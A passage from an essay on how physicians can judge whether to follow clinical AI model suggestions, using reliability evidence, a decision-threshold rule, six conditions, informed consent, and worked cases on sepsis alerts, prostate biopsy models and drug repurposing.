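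She also needs to know which outcomes the network uses to rank treatments. If it uses survival alone, she might reasonably accept slightly worse odds of survival to keep her breasts. Bjerring and Busch agree that a patient's values can override the ranking.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that trust in an algorithm should rest on its reliability and does not require transparency. In their view, a physician is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. She can be responsible for using the algorithm without fully understanding it, as she is when she uses an MRI scanner. They add that software meant to show how a black box works is itself an algorithm, so anyone who doubts the black box has no better reason to trust the software.

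They list four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

- its results match known solutions and experimental data
- its results don't depend on some artificial feature of the model
- it has a record of successes and failures in use
- experts have examined and endorsed it

A record of use is weaker evidence than it seems. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first Epic sepsis model before independent researchers had evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how well a model is calibrated across a population. Checking for artificial features is a stricter test. The septic-shock policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained would have failed it, because starting the program from a different random point was enough to change most of the recommendations.

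"Most of the time" is also a vague standard. Durán and Jongsma use the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Even if it were right for 60% of patients, a physician would want to know what happened to the other 40% before following it.

Physicians can trust an algorithm's result and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups are trying to be safe, but they disagree about which mistake is worse.

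Understanding is therefore best treated as evidence about whether a suggestion is right, not as a separate requirement. It is usually weaker evidence than a good trial, and it matters most when no good trial has been done.

### Price's checks

Price concluded in 2017 that physicians and hospitals are badly placed to judge whether a black-box algorithm's answers are accurate. He would require them to check the developer's expertise and whether independent researchers have validated the algorithm, both of which they can judge.

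Developers' expertise is a weaker check on an algorithm than independent validation. Watson for Oncology produced unsafe recommendations despite the expertise of IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering's cancer specialists. Independent validation is needed because developers' own figures tend to overstate performance. *Big data research is everyone's research*, a report by an epilepsy commission, finds that performance almost always drops when independent investigators test a model. It also finds that most published models are either never independently tested or tested poorly.

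In 2018 Price proposed a fuller validation process. Developers first show that they used well-vetted techniques and high-quality data, then test the algorithm on independent data. The last step, according to Tech Xplore's *Law professor suggests a way to validate and integrate deep learning* (2018), is to develop performance standards that stand up to real-world evidence. TechNewsLit connects the proposal to the fact that algorithms change, whereas drug and device makers try to keep their products the same. A hospital can keep measuring a model's performance as the model changes, which is not possible with a single trial.

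Each step would catch a different failure. A review of the training data should have caught the invented cases used to train Watson, and testing on independent data revealed the first Epic sepsis model's poor performance. The hypothetical radiotherapy model could pass both steps and still shorten patients' lives, so measuring performance in use has to include how patients fare.

Published checklists can also leave out whether patients did better. *A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence* does not include this among its nine questions for physicians reading a study of a model. Its questions are good ones, including whether the test set was large enough, whether the researchers compared the model with experts, and whether the model is being used in the diagnostic context it was trained in.

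### How likely the suggestion has to be right

Even a model that passes these checks will sometimes be wrong, so the physician has to decide how much doubt she can accept. Let *p* be the probability that following the suggestion would leave this patient better off than usual care would. Let *G* be the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't, both in the same unit, such as months of good health. The loss includes side effects and any benefit of usual care that the patient gives up.

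The expected gain from switching is *p* × *G*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Switching is worthwhile when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

This follows the same logic as a treatment threshold, but the probability is now that the advice is right.

| Situation | Gain | Loss | Switch if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much to gain, little to lose | 4 | 1 | 20% |
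| Usual care already works well | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Last resort | 20 | 1 | about 5% |

It can therefore make sense to follow a suggestion that is probably wrong or reject one that is right three times out of four. The rule also explains the disagreement over the premature baby. If one group of doctors thinks late treatment is nine times as bad as unnecessary antibiotics, they should treat at any risk above 10%. If the other group thinks it is three times as bad, their threshold is 25%. A baby with a 15% risk would get antibiotics from the first group but not from the second.

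The rule matters only when the model and the physician disagree, so *p* is the model's accuracy in those cases, which is lower than its overall accuracy. Take the earlier physician who picks the better of two drugs for 75% of patients, and the model that does so for 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 2,000 patients, only the model is right for about 425 (0.85 × 0.25 × 2,000) and only the physician is right for about 225 (0.15 × 0.75 × 2,000). They disagree on about 650 patients, and the model is right for about 65% of them. That is high enough to follow the model if the gain and the loss are equal, but not if the loss is four times the gain.

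The chance that a drug works for a disease also differs from *p*, because a drug that works doesn't help every patient. If 7% of a graph model's flagged pairs work, as estimated earlier, and a drug that works helps four in ten patients, *p* is 2.8%. That is below the last-resort threshold, even though 7% is above it.

Good results from independent validation raise *p*, as does a randomized trial in which patients did better when their physicians had the model's advice. Updating the model or moving it to a different hospital lowers *p* until someone tests it again. Agreement from a second model raises *p* only to the extent that the two models could have made different mistakes. An explanation raises *p* only if wrong suggestions are less likely than right ones to come with an equally convincing explanation.

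The effect of new evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the suggestion were right than if it were wrong. Suppose the gout drug starts with a 7% chance of working, or odds of 7 to 93, and a small pilot study then has a good result. If such studies have good results for 60% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, the odds rise sixfold to 42 to 93, a 31% chance. The drug would then be a much better candidate, though it would still probably fail.

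Physicians rarely know *p* precisely, but they can try a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the decision is clear. If not, it is worth finding out more before switching.

### Six conditions for following a suggestion

When a physician has no figure for *p*, she can ask whether the following conditions hold.

1. The patient resembles those on whom researchers tested the model. Otherwise the test results may not apply to her. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.
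2. The output answers the decision at hand. A low risk of dying in hospital doesn't show that a patient would be safe at home.
3. The evidence matches the claim. Accurate predictions support a risk score, but a choice between drugs usually needs a randomized comparison, and a new use needs results from patients with that disease.
4. The physician knows no decisive fact that the model lacks. If she does, the model's average performance is a poor guide to this patient.
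5. The harm is reversible, and the physician can monitor the response. She can then stop before a mistake does much damage.
6. The patient knows about the suggestion and agrees to follow it. She bears the consequences, and only she can decide how much each one matters to her.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that should override a prediction. A formula might predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Physicians, however, see such exceptions too often. At the Kenyan clinics, reviewers judged that officers who didn't act fully on a red alert had usually been wrong. A physician needs a specific fact to reject a suggestion, such as an allergy to the recommended drug, rather than a vague feeling that the patient is different.

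Monitoring can change the decision by reducing the loss from taking the wrong drug. Suppose the right drug would bring a gain of 4 and a year on the wrong one a loss of 4, so the threshold is 50%. If a test after one month reliably shows whether the drug is working, the physician can stop it early. The loss might then fall to 1 and the threshold to 20%. The test must measure something that tracks what matters to the patient. Glucose does this better than blood pressure does in septic shock.

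The table shows where each condition comes from. "Synthesis" means the condition is inferred from the trials and failures described earlier, and no single author proposed it.

| Condition | What it affects | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients | *p* | London; Price on independent validation |
| Output answers the decision | Whether *p* can be estimated at all | London |
| Evidence matches the claim | *p* | London on trials; the different standard for each use is a synthesis |
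| No decisive missing fact | *p* | Meehl; its use here is a synthesis |
| Reversible and monitored | Loss | Synthesis |
| Patient informed and willing | Gain and loss, as she values them | Law and medical ethics |

The switching rule is ordinary decision theory, and applying it to a model's advice is also a synthesis. Nobody has tested whether using the rule or these six conditions improves physicians' decisions.

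### Informed consent

In English law, as Berz summarizes it, a doctor must tell the patient about the nature, risks and benefits of a proposed treatment and about the alternatives. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) requires disclosure of material risks, including those a reasonable person would consider significant. Even a 1% to 2% risk of paralysis from an operation counts as material. Professional guidance also requires the doctor to explain uncertainty about the diagnosis or outcome. Leaving out a material risk may be negligent if knowing about it would have changed the patient's choice.

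Some American states use a similar test, while others use an older one based on what physicians customarily disclose. American courts have generally not required physicians to tell patients that a use is off-label.

These rules mainly concern the treatment, so they don't settle whether a patient must hear that a model suggested it. Price asked how physicians could obtain informed consent at all when they can't know why the treatment should work. A reasonable answer, based on the idea of material risk, is that the patient needs to know about the model's role if the physician would not have proposed the treatment without it, because the quality of the model's evidence is part of the risk she is taking. She has little reason to care whether an alert prompted a nurse to examine her.

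The physician would have to tell the woman with heart failure that a computer search picked the gout drug and that nobody has tested it for her condition. The physician would also have to tell her about its known side effects and the established drugs she could take instead. None of this requires explaining how the model works.

Durán and Jongsma recommend showing patients a ranked list of suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each. In their view, a system that offers only one treatment threatens the patient's freedom to choose, whether or not the system is opaque. PETRUSHKA, the tool for choosing antidepressants, already works much as they recommend.

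Consent can't make up for other conditions that haven't been met. A patient who agrees to take an untested drug has accepted the risk, but her consent doesn't make the drug more likely to help her.

### A sepsis alert

Suppose the updated Epic sepsis model sends an alert about a man on a ward in Michigan, where Wong and colleagues tested it. Independent researchers have checked the model's predictions on similar patients at the same hospital. If the decision is whether to examine him, the alert easily meets the conditions. An examination does almost no harm, and his general consent to hospital care covers it. But the nurse might know a decisive fact, such as that a physician examined him for sepsis ten minutes ago.

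About one alert in 35 there was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. An early examination won't help every patient who has sepsis, so *p* is at most about 3%. At 3%, examining him is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one case early outweighs the burden of 34 unnecessary checks. Most people would accept that many checks for a disease that kills so many, unless staff would have caught nearly all the cases anyway.

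If late treatment is nine times as bad as unnecessary antibiotics, the physician should treat him only if his probability of sepsis is above 10%. After the alert it is only 3%, so the alert alone doesn't justify antibiotics. She can order a blood test instead. Suppose the test is positive in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. A positive result would raise the odds of sepsis from 1:34 to 8:34, a probability of about 19%, and she should treat him. A negative result would lower the probability to less than 1%. The test is worth doing because its result determines whether she treats him. If he already has dangerously low blood pressure, she shouldn't wait for the result before starting antibiotics.

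### A negative biopsy result

A man with intermediate-risk prostate cancer is about to start radiotherapy. His physician would normally add four months of hormone therapy, but the biopsy model classifies him as negative, which suggests leaving it out.

The model was built for this decision, and the evidence comes from a randomized trial. It is less certain that the patient resembles those in the trial, which enrolled most of its patients in the 1990s and used lower doses of radiation than hospitals give now. The physician may also have information that the model doesn't use, such as a scan suggesting that the tumour has grown beyond the prostate. The condition about harm is the hardest to meet because, although doctors can monitor his PSA and start hormones later, a metastasis may take years to appear and is rarely curable.

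The patient's values therefore matter a great deal. In the trial, hormones prevented a metastasis in about 0.5% of men with a negative result. If 200 such men go without hormones, one has a metastasis that treatment would have prevented, and the other 199 avoid the side effects without giving up any benefit. So *p* is 99.5%, and a man should skip the hormones unless he considers a metastasis more than 199 times as bad as the side effects. The table repeats the calculation for the pessimistic end of the trial's range and for a positive result.

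| Model's result | Men in whom hormones prevent a metastasis | Skip hormones if a metastasis is less than this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, best estimate | 0.5% | 199 |
| Negative, pessimistic estimate | 3.7% | 26 |
| Positive, best estimate | 10.5% | 8.5 |

A man who thinks a metastasis is 300 times as bad should take the hormones whatever the model's result, and one who thinks it only five times as bad should skip them. The test is a waste of money for both. A man who thinks it 50 times as bad should skip the hormones if the best estimate is right but take them if the pessimistic one is, so he would benefit from more information.

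A second opinion could help him, especially if the other specialist reviews his case before seeing the model's result, to guard against automation bias. If she also recommends leaving out hormone therapy, for her own reasons, that strengthens the case for leaving it out. If she disagrees, her reasons may reveal a fact the model lacks. He could also ask about joining a trial such as GUIDANCE, which tests lighter treatment for men with low scores on the Decipher gene test, if it is still enrolling.

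### The gout drug

The suggestion for the woman with heart failure fails nearly every condition. Nobody has tested the drug on patients like her. The score measures how closely the pairing resembles known treatments, which is not what her physician has to decide. A graph model doesn't account for how well her kidneys work or what other drugs she takes. Monitoring would catch some side effects, but heart failure gets better and worse on its own, so her physician could learn little from her progress about whether the drug was helping. The only condition that could clearly be met is her informed consent.

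The earlier estimate of *p*, only about 2.8%, supports the same conclusion. The threshold might be 20% if she added the suggested drug to her usual ones, and 50% or more if she took it in place of drug A or drug B, because she would give up a treatment known to work. Since *p* is below both thresholds, her physician should not prescribe the drug.

If researchers are testing the drug for heart failure, she could instead join the trial and keep her established treatment. The trial team would monitor her for side effects, and the results would show future patients whether the drug works. If no trial exists, the physician can pass the idea on to researchers, who are much better able to use it.

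The answer can change for a patient who has run out of options. The physicians treating the man with Castleman disease had both a score and a biological reason to try adalimumab, and they had long experience of its side effects in other patients. He had so much to gain that even a fairly small chance of success justified trying it, before anyone knew that he would recover.

Even a dying patient usually has something to lose. He may value a few comfortable weeks at home very highly, and a drug that puts him in hospital could take them away. If the possible gain is 20 but the loss is 5 instead of 1, the threshold for trying the drug rises from about 5% to 20%. His physician should ask what he hopes to do with the time he has left before deciding that the loss is small.

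Where possible, such patients should also receive the drug within a study. In the Dutch DRUP study, researchers give a drug to eight similar patients and continue only if at least one benefits. If the drug helps 30% of such patients, the chance that none of the eight benefits and the researchers wrongly drop it is only about 6% (0.7⁸). If it helps 5%, the chance that none benefits is about 66%, so researchers drop most of the weak candidates after eight patients.
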